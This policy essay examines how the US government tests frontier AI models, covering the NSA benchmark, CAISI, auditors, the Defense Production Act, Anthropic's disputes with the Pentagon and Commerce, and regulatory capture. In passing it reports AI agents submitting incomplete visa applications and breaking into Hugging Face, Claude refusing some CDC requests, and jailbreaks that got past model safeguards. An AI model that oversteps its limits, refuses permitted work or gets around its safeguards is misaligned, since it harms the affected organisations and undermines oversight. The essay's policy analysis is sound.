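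The obvious number to publish for AI is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can estimate before starting. An earlier US threshold was 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the European Union's AI Act. But more efficient methods can produce the same capability with less computing, and further training can make a model much more dangerous without putting it over the threshold. De Mooy would therefore use a number only as a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous capabilities. This is a sensible compromise because publishing the screen would not reveal the secret questions.

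De Mooy also wants a fixed end to each review. The order does not specify when the 30 days begin, whether officials can extend them or what happens when they run out. She would let the company release the model when time is up unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Without that rule, a developer may feel it must wait for an approval that, according to the order, it does not need.

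Smaller developers are in a worse position. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for the framework to be published. A developer that doesn't know the criteria cannot easily judge whether to volunteer, and may learn too late that customers expect its model to have been through the process.

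The choice of trusted partners may affect the wider economy more than the designation itself. A bank that gets a powerful model early can find flaws in its own systems months before a rival can. De Mooy said in August that roughly 100 organisations had access, with no published rules on eligibility. Tom's Hardware reported a warning from an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that officials could use the selection against companies they disliked.

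Joint selection offers only partial protection against favouritism. A developer may prefer its largest customers, and officials may prefer companies on good terms with the White House. Each can object to the other's choices, but nobody speaks for the organisations left out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The PHP Foundation would then have a strong claim because millions of websites depend on its code, while a large retailer that only runs other people's software would have a weaker one. Rejected applicants should also be told why, so that they can correct a mistake.

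### A federally funded research centre

Mingyan Liu, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' paper, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the standard is faulty, nobody outside the process has the expertise and the access to notice. A threshold that is too high would let a dangerous model through unreviewed, while one that is too low would waste testers' time and delay useful products.

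The order is unclear about the director's exact powers. It requires three agencies to develop the benchmarking process and determine the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That phrase could mean the threshold, the verdict on a particular model, or both. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, takes it to mean the verdict. Even if that is correct, the director helps write the test and then rules on the result, so Liu's objection mostly stands. The officials the director must consult could catch some errors, but they cannot overrule the decision.

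Her remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres depend on federal money, but contractors run them. They exist to do research that neither the government nor the private sector can do well enough alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). Each centre's long-term relationship with its sponsoring agency is supposed to help it recruit and keep technical experts and give objective advice.

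Liu wants the Pentagon to designate centres to run the evaluations, and suggests four: a security engineering centre run by MITRE, a computing centre run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and experience with AI or cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the programme that checks cloud services before agencies use them.

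This would give the centres considerable independence from developers but much less from the government. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, so that centre would be an awkward choice to check the NSA director's work. A Pentagon laboratory might also hesitate to criticise a Pentagon agency's benchmark, even if it found serious faults. The Energy Department's laboratories at Oak Ridge and Livermore are also federally funded research centres, and they would be better placed to criticise the benchmark because they answer to another department. They could also help with nuclear and biological questions, where the NSA has less to offer.

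Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks existing contracts and facilities make this manageable. That is probably right about cost, but time is a bigger problem because a contract does not make a 40-hour test run any faster, and the government has only 30 days. Having the assessor check the benchmark itself between releases may solve this. The assessor could run the test on older models whose abilities are well known, look for questions that are faulty or too easy, and see whether another team gets the same scores. Only borderline cases would then need a second opinion within the 30 days.

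Another Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would combine this design with civilian leadership in a new centre serving the Commerce Department. The centre's work would include measuring AI models and finding security risks. It could recruit from the same pool as the companies while staying independent of commercial interests, which would do much to solve CAISI's hiring problem. But Congress would have to fund it, and it would need time to build the secure facilities that older laboratories already have.

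### Private auditors and the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment. According to Mascellino, it describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and have an internal team check that its controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

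The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or specify a testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor and help decide what counts as good practice.

On December 3 the administration met the signatories and set deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same date.

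The order of these deadlines is a little odd. An auditor may start work a month before the company has set the minimum standards, and the board committee may meet before the auditor has had time to find much. The first review will probably show that the right people are in place, but learning whether the controls work will take longer.

Private auditors can match industry pay more easily than a government office can, start without waiting for Congress, and work inside a company throughout the year. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research already know how to test frontier models. Engineers may also speak more freely to an auditor outside the government.

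The main drawback of using outside auditors is that the company they evaluate pays them. An auditor that gives harsh verdicts may lose the contract to one that doesn't. Accounting has the same problem, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. No such body exists for AI auditors. A cheaper improvement would be to let CAISI approve a list of auditors, set a minimum period for each contract and require the company to explain any early dismissal.

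The accord quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* calls for assessments of whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". An honest auditor could find that a filter works as intended even though it would miss an attack its designers never imagined. Such assessments evaluate product safety, and an auditor cannot evaluate threats without intelligence on adversaries. The auditor also reports to the company's board, so the government may never see the findings.

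### The Super Intelligence Force and who does what

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

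The group has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027, one day after the accord's January deadline. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reported that the group will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and recommend improvements that need no new legal powers.

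Its charter is reportedly somewhat broader. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report will cover standards for advanced models, cybersecurity, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. The group will also look at biosecurity and at threats to sectors such as energy, finance and water. The group could therefore recommend filling the gap that the June order left in biology.

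El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that when the group began, nothing public gave it a role in enforcing the accord. By December its members were meeting the signatories and setting deadlines, so it has become the accord's informal supervisor, but it still has no power to punish a company that misses a deadline.

This body would be a poor choice to run the evaluations. One of its leaders regulates business, another works for a department that buys AI, and its chair oversees the intelligence agencies. A developer that spoke frankly to it about an unfixed flaw would be telling a regulator and a customer. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

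| Body | Role in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps to develop the classified cyber benchmark, and its director designates covered frontier models |
| CAISI | Makes voluntary testing agreements, runs unclassified evaluations and writes guidance |
| CISA | Helps to run the benchmark and framework, and protects civilian federal networks |
| Treasury | Shares responsibility for the framework and leads the clearinghouse for software flaws |
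| National cyber director | Advises on designations and coordinates cyber policy |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates policy, prepares the 120-day report and follows up on the accord |
| Companies' auditors | Will check each company's own controls |

These roles overlap, and in July the Congressional Research Service noted that the order left it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark. The June national security memorandum adds to the overlap by allowing the NSA's AI Security Center to do joint testing with industry, which is close to what CAISI does under its own agreements.

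Agencies can still cooperate when they need to. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that their joint October guidance on control incidents drew on CAISI's experience testing frontier models. In December the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office issued a joint statement on the cryptographic weaknesses that AI developers had found. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the three offices had first assessed the danger with the companies. Businesses therefore heard a single official judgement.

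### One lead body or several

The case for a single lead agency is partly practical. A developer with an unreleased model wants one contact, one confidentiality agreement and one set of security rules. Every additional agency that holds the model's details gives spies another target. If three agencies share a decision, each can assume that another has checked the difficult part, and Congress will struggle to work out who was responsible for a mistake.

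Several bodies are better than one at finding errors, as the outside testers' disagreement over GPT-6.2 Astra suggests. No single agency has all the necessary expertise. The NSA, for example, knows networks, while the Energy Department knows nuclear weapons. A group can also better survive political trouble, because if the White House sidelined CAISI, another part of the government could keep testing.

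Most of these advantages can be combined if one body manages the relationship with companies and others do some of the testing. CAISI is the best candidate to manage that relationship. It already has agreements with the main developers, covers biological and chemical risks as well as cyber, and can bring in experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. The NSA would run the classified cyber tests, a research centre outside the Pentagon would check the benchmark, and private auditors would examine the companies' controls.

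Britain already works roughly this way. UK AISI leads, and the National Cyber Security Centre helps with cyber tests. The United States would first have to give CAISI a permanent director, more money and a mandate that the White House could not quietly take away. Without these changes, the NSA will still lead on cyber in practice, and it will be unclear who leads on biology or loss of control.

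## Should companies take part by choice or by law?

American developers voluntarily let the government test their unreleased models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But in 2026 the government threatened one developer with compulsion, excluded it from military work and ordered it to block foreigners from using two of its models. A company deciding whether to take part has to consider what officials could do to it, even though testing is voluntary.

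### Arguments for each approach

Voluntary agreements are quick to set up. CAISI announced three in May 2026, while Congress had passed none of the bills on frontier developers' duties by November. Agreements are also easy to change, whereas a law that had fixed the required cyber tests a year ago would probably now require some that the newest models always pass. Zelikow and colleagues want voluntary guidance first, with formal technical standards to follow as the research matures.

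Supporters also expect companies to be more open when they take part by choice. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the two sides need a dialogue that is "candid and comprehensive" without holding companies back, according to MeriTalk (2026). The joint testing of 2025 supports this view, because a law probably could not have specified in advance everything OpenAI did for UK AISI.

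One argument for legal duties is that companies can stay out of a voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service warns that such a scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Anthropic has already withheld one model from UK AISI before its release, and Meta was not on the list of companies with CAISI agreements in May.

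A law would also treat competitors equally. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that gives the government 30 days with a model may lose customers to a rival that skips the review. And a law is harder for a new president to cancel than an executive order. Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's main order on AI, including its reporting rules for developers, on his first day back in office.

Voluntary schemes can become hard to refuse. Ropes & Gray expect that if most developers join the review under the June order, courts and customers may come to treat it as the normal standard of care, and companies that stay out may face informal pressure. Those companies would then bear some of the burdens of a legal duty without the published rules or right of appeal that come with one.

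How someone weighs these arguments depends largely on whether they worry more about developers not taking part or about developers taking part but telling testers as little as they can. For product safety evaluation, not taking part is probably worse, because a tester with basic access can still find a lot even if the developer says little. Threat evaluation relies much more on the developer's engineers, so reluctant cooperation may be worth little. An American law would also do little about Chinese open-weight models.

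### The Defense Production Act

Zelikow and colleagues cite four provisions of the Defense Production Act of 1950 as sources of power to compel companies. The Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

| Provision | What the essay wants to use it for | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Title I, section 4511(a) | Claiming chips, energy and software | Putting government orders first, making companies accept contracts, and allocating goods and services |
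| Title III, section 4533 | Setting up the partnership and making firms take part | Purchases, purchase commitments and other support for industry |
| Title VII, section 4554 | Safety and security rules for the work | Regulations and orders to carry out the Act |
| Title VII, section 4555 | Finding out what companies are doing | Demands for information |

The essay seems to put the Act's main power to compel companies in the wrong part of the Act. It relies on a Title III clause about moving emerging technologies from commercial research into national defence, which it describes as coercive. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president "may make provision" for such moves, but nothing in the section requires a company to cooperate. Before signing a contract, the president normally has to determine in writing that industry could not otherwise be expected to supply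 what is needed in time. Spending more than $50 million on one shortfall normally requires an act of Congress.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) supports the usual reading, describing Title III as a source of financial incentives and Title I as the power to make companies accept contracts. Title III could still help pay companies that are willing to do threat evaluation. It allows purchase commitments of up to ten years, the sort of long contract the essay recommends, though Congress would have to provide the money.

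Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the government regularly uses Title I of the act to move its own orders to the front of a company's queue. Its Title I power to force new contracts on companies and allocate their services is much broader but largely untested. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

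Priority over other customers would probably be enough to get chips or computing time for threat evaluation. An unreleased model with its safeguards switched off would be harder to get, because the developer could argue that it doesn't sell such a product. Commerce Department rules let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks an order to retrain a model would look even more like a demand for a new product, and it might also raise free-speech questions. The Act is therefore weakest for some of the work that Zelikow and colleagues care about most, such as retraining a frontier model on the data an adversary might use.

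The power to demand information suits AI better. In 2023 Biden used it to make developers report on their training runs, adversarial test results and model weights. A future president could use it again without a new law.

Title VII also protects some voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust law. Congress has made that protection permanent (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Title VII might give developers some of the protection that Representative Latta's amendment would provide. The original Act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so the Act no longer offers a clear basis for seizing a developer.

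Most of the Act could lapse next week. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved its expiry date from September 30 to December 11. Trump signed the temporary funding law containing the extension in early September, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that the Act had already lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts that give them priority over other customers, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. This somewhat weakens the argument for legislation on the grounds that it lasts.

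A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The limit would only modestly restrict the use of Title I for AI, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

### Duties in Europe, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have all imposed some legal duties on frontier developers. Their laws mainly concern the safety of companies' own products.

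| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
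| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European law goes furthest because it lets the European Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. California and New York mostly require a company to explain its precautions and report what goes wrong. A developer could comply with both state laws without giving government testers access to an unreleased model.

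None of these laws requires companies to help governments study an adversary's AI. The EU Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would be poorly suited to such work even if the Commission had enough staff. To study threats beyond the companies' own products, governments would still depend on contracts and willing partners.

The state laws may not last either. In December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge state rules on AI, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. The bills in Congress take different approaches. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing of frontier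 models.

Mandatory incident reporting has the best chance of winning the current administration's support. On October 17 Clayton said that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat" and that the Super Intelligence Force was considering requiring such reports. His example was Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. MeriTalk also quotes Clayton on liability for products that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

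A legal duty to report incidents makes sense because companies have the least reason to volunteer the embarrassing ones. Reporting also takes little effort and does not delay a release. But strict liability could discourage companies from looking for incidents, much as it can discourage testing, so a prompt, honest report should reduce the penalty. The duty should also cover near misses.

If Congress renews the information powers in the Defense Production Act, the administration may be able to use them to require reports without a separate law. Republicans criticised Biden's use of the same powers as overreach, so this would be an awkward reversal.

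### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

The Pentagon seemed happy with Anthropic until late 2025. According to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

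In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

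Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, saw the issue as who decides how the military uses its tools. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

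As Rozenshtein observed at the time, those threats are hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the other that the military could not do without it. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act this way would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

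Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company. The government later told a court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

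The Pentagon based its designations on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Anthropic (2026) told one court that it did not receive the formal determination, dated March 3, until March 19.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 26 | The California district court temporarily blocks the designation under the narrower law |
| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to pause the designation under the broader law |
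| August 27 | The California court rules against the government and sets aside the narrower designation |
| September 25 | The Washington court upholds the broader designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |
| November 18 | The government opposes a rehearing |

The California court thought the government's evidence was thin. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after taking two of the three disputed actions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, and the court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back door into the models it had delivered. The government's remaining claim was that officials could not trust a company that had criticised them in the press. The court held that punishing Anthropic for its criticism violated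 the First Amendment, and that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

The California case depended partly on a law about sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reasons. He concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. He also accepted that a clean break was more practical than a slow review of each use.

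The court's majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the majority's reading of the law would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked.

The Pentagon's worry had some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a refusal during a military operation could be much more serious. But Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve that problem. And while nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, the designation went well beyond ending a contract.

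The Washington ruling poses a particular problem for threat evaluation. Government testers often help developers strengthen the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. If that training counts as manipulation, a developer that explains it candidly may give officials grounds to designate the company. According to the National Law Review, the ruling could even cover a supplier's ability to send out software updates, which every developer needs to repair its filters.

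The dispute did not end all cooperation. CAISI's testing agreement with Anthropic continued in revised form, and sources told CNN that the company was deeply involved in drafting Executive Order 14409 (Gold, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*). Anthropic was apparently willing to work with one part of the government while suing another, which is a good reason to keep testing in a civilian institute, away from the officials who buy and use AI. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case when the government filed its opposition (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

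### The export-control order of June 12

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country, according to an Axios report that Gold cites. To be sure of complying, the company cut off every customer. Many of its foreign employees were also barred from using the models.

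Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days earlier. The Commerce Department's action did not strictly contradict the order's promise about licensing, which was only that the section on frontier models creates no licensing power, because export controls come from other laws. Still, a company that had relied on the promise to predict how the administration would behave had good reason to feel misled.

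Anthropic said the government gave no specific details of its concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against cyber misuse, which it had released to the public the week before. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that almost all releases would stop if officials recalled every model with so narrow a weakness.

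David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a very different account. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, and that the administration was "frankly bewildered" by the company's resistance to a safety request. He wanted Anthropic to fix it so the government could lift the control and Fable 5 could return as soon as possible.

The warning seems to have come from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times cites reports that Amazon researchers had found weaknesses in the model and that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with senior officials. Amazon declined to describe any such conversations.

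The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic had refused to repair it. On seriousness, Anthropic was right to ask how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do with other models. UK AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a rule against any jailbreak would leave nothing on the market. But a demonstration that finds a few minor flaws does not show the most a jailbroken Fable 5 could do. Fable 5 was closely related to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. To settle the question, testers would have needed to do proper elicitation with the jailbreak in place and enough time to look for harder flaws.

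The alleged refusal is harder to judge without the messages between the company and officials. Anthropic may have declined to make a repair, or thought that one narrow jailbreak did not justify stricter filters when users were already complaining that the existing ones blocked too much, or both.

Access returned around July 1, based on De Mooy's count of 19 days, after the government relaxed the order. The public statements made in June cannot show whether Anthropic strengthened the safeguards first. If it did, that would suggest officials had identified something it could fix, but if it didn't, their original evidence would look weaker.

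CAISI's private report on ChatGPT Agent led to a fix within one business day, but the report on Fable 5 led to a shutdown for customers worldwide. A developer that expects a shutdown will be more careful about whom it invites to test its models and what it lets testers record. Officials had reason for distrust too, because they had to rely largely on the company's judgement that a dangerous-looking weakness was minor.

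### Would clearer law have made cooperation last?

Clearer law would probably have helped in June. A statute could have let the government restrict a model only after showing that a weakness gave attackers significantly more help than they could get elsewhere. The law would also have required officials to share the demonstration with Anthropic and give it a few days to respond or fix the weakness, except in an emergency. The two sides might still have disagreed, but their argument would have been about evidence, and customers might never have lost access.

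The Pentagon case shows the limits of procedural protections. The broader procurement law already gives suppliers notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth declared the matter urgent and acted first. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026), Anthropic objects in its petition that the majority excused the procedural failings as harmless, reasoning that an earlier hearing would not have changed the decision. A right to a hearing does little to constrain an official who can declare an emergency alone and whose mistakes courts will excuse afterwards.

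Appeals also have to be quick. The first ruling in Anthropic's favour came 23 days after the formal designation, which is fast for a court but longer than the whole June shutdown. The Washington court took 206 days to decide, and in that time a developer may have replaced a frontier model twice. Judges can sometimes suspend an order within days, but they are often reluctant to when officials cite national security. In April the Washington court declined to pause the ban, partly because of "an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. A small panel with security clearances and technical advisers could rule on a model restriction within a week or so.

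There is a reasonable case that clear legal powers would make cooperation worse. Officials now have to stretch old export rules or procurement laws to cover AI, and they might use a power designed for it far more often. Developers' lawyers would also start treating every conversation with a tester as possible evidence, so engineers would say less. That could weaken informal work like that between OpenAI and UK AISI.

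But vague powers have a similar effect. Rozenshtein quotes the former judge James Baker, who wrote that a power's availability alone can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result. Hegseth only had to make the threat of using the Defense Production Act believable, whether or not he was sure it applied to Claude. A developer facing several vague powers has to prepare for the worst use of each, and its lawyers will probably be just as cautious as they would be under a clear law.

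A narrow set of legal duties would keep most of the advantages of both approaches. The largest developers would have to report serious incidents, tell the government before releasing a much more capable model, and give a civilian tester basic access for a fixed period. After that period, they could release the model without permission. More intensive testing, such as switching off safeguards one by one or retraining a model on an adversary's data, would remain voluntary or under contract because it depends on cooperation that a court cannot compel.

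Congress would also need to stop officials from getting around the new rules. If the Commerce Department could still use an export control to withdraw a model over a jailbreak, or the Pentagon could use a tester's notes to justify a designation, the statute would add another power to those developers already fear. The statute should be the only route for restricting an American model on safety grounds, and it should bar agencies from using testers' information in contract disputes. An administration might resist these limits, but without them a developer would have little reason to tell a tester more than the law required.

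## What guards against capture and excessive secrecy?

Rules that protect developers from officials also make it harder for outsiders to check the testers. A government tester works closely with a few companies on information that both sides have promised to keep secret. Over time it may come to serve those companies instead of the public, which is known as regulatory capture. This can also happen to CAISI and UK AISI, which test but don't regulate. Even without bribes, testers may be captured because they depend on the companies, share their outlook and hear mostly their side.

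### How capture could happen

UK AISI and CAISI see unreleased models only because developers let them. A tester who thinks a harsh report will lose the institute access to the next model has a reason to soften it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI after the institute publicly described Mythos 5's misbehaviour. The two events may be unconnected, but other testers will have noticed their order. CAISI has little protection if a company complains to the White House because, as Transformer points out, its duties are not set out in law. A legal right to basic access would help most. An easier step would be for each institute to publish a list of the models it asked to test but didn't get.

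Staff also move between the institutes and developers, and the institutes need people who have worked for a developer. A tester's next job poses a greater risk than their last one, because someone who hopes to join a developer next year may not want to embarrass it now. A long ban on leaving to work for developers would make hiring even harder, so it seems better to keep testers from evaluating the models of any company they have recently worked for or are talking to about a job.

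Developers also control much of what testers see. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, not early versions. Testing near-final models suits product safety evaluation, but a company may use a powerful model internally long before it plans to sell it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased OpenAI model. Testers should at least record which versions a developer has, which ones it supplied and what it refused to explain.

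Finally, both sides have reasons to want favorable results. A company wants to tell customers that the government has tested its model, and an institute wants to show that its work makes products safer. NIST describes the renamed CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, with a role in "harnessing" commercial AI as well as securing it. The Federal Aviation Administration similarly combined promoting aviation with regulating it until 1996, when Congress removed promotion from its mission after a crash in Florida raised doubts about its oversight.

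There is little sign so far that companies have captured either institute. UK AISI has reported ways around the safeguards of every system it tested and published an embarrassing account of its own July incident. CAISI is harder to judge because it publishes less, and the clearest pressure on it has come from the White House.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of every airliner, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has acted for the FAA, reviewing designs and test results to decide whether they meet the agency's rules. Boeing pays and manages these employees. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45 staff.

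The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing expanded MCAS to work at lower speeds and to move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

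A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. The agency's engineers therefore never assessed the complete system. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the expansion of MCAS's operating range. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

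The Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee published the harshest account in September 2020. It reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The investigators also found that FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on other safety questions.

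Secrecy made things worse after the first crash. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public did not learn of the estimate until a congressional hearing in December 2019.

In 2019, the FAA took over the final certification of each new MAX. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve new members of a manufacturer's unit individually, and to check the assumptions behind certain critical features before delegating work on them. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose more safety information and penalises managers who interfere with authorised employees.

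These changes kept delegation and made it harder to abuse, but problems remained. In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing MAX in flight because bolts were missing. A month later, an expert group required by the 2020 law found that Boeing's reforms had made retaliation against authorised employees harder but still possible. The FAA began letting Boeing issue some final certificates again in September 2025.

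### What carries over to AI

Zelikow and colleagues compare the problem to aircraft testing, where the government also lacks the expertise and equipment to do everything itself. The imbalance in staff is similar, and it may get worse, because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies in charge of the classified cyber benchmark, has been shrinking. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that the Trump administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

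The fragmented review of MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, is an even closer parallel to AI testing. Responsibility for examining AI models is split among the National Security Agency (NSA), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the companies' own auditors. Each could do its part well while nobody notices that a model is both good at hacking and bad at staying within its instructions. Late changes are also a risk. MCAS became more powerful after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had started reviewing it, and developers often alter a model or its safeguards after outsiders have tested it. A developer should have to tell testers about any change large enough to make their results unreliable.

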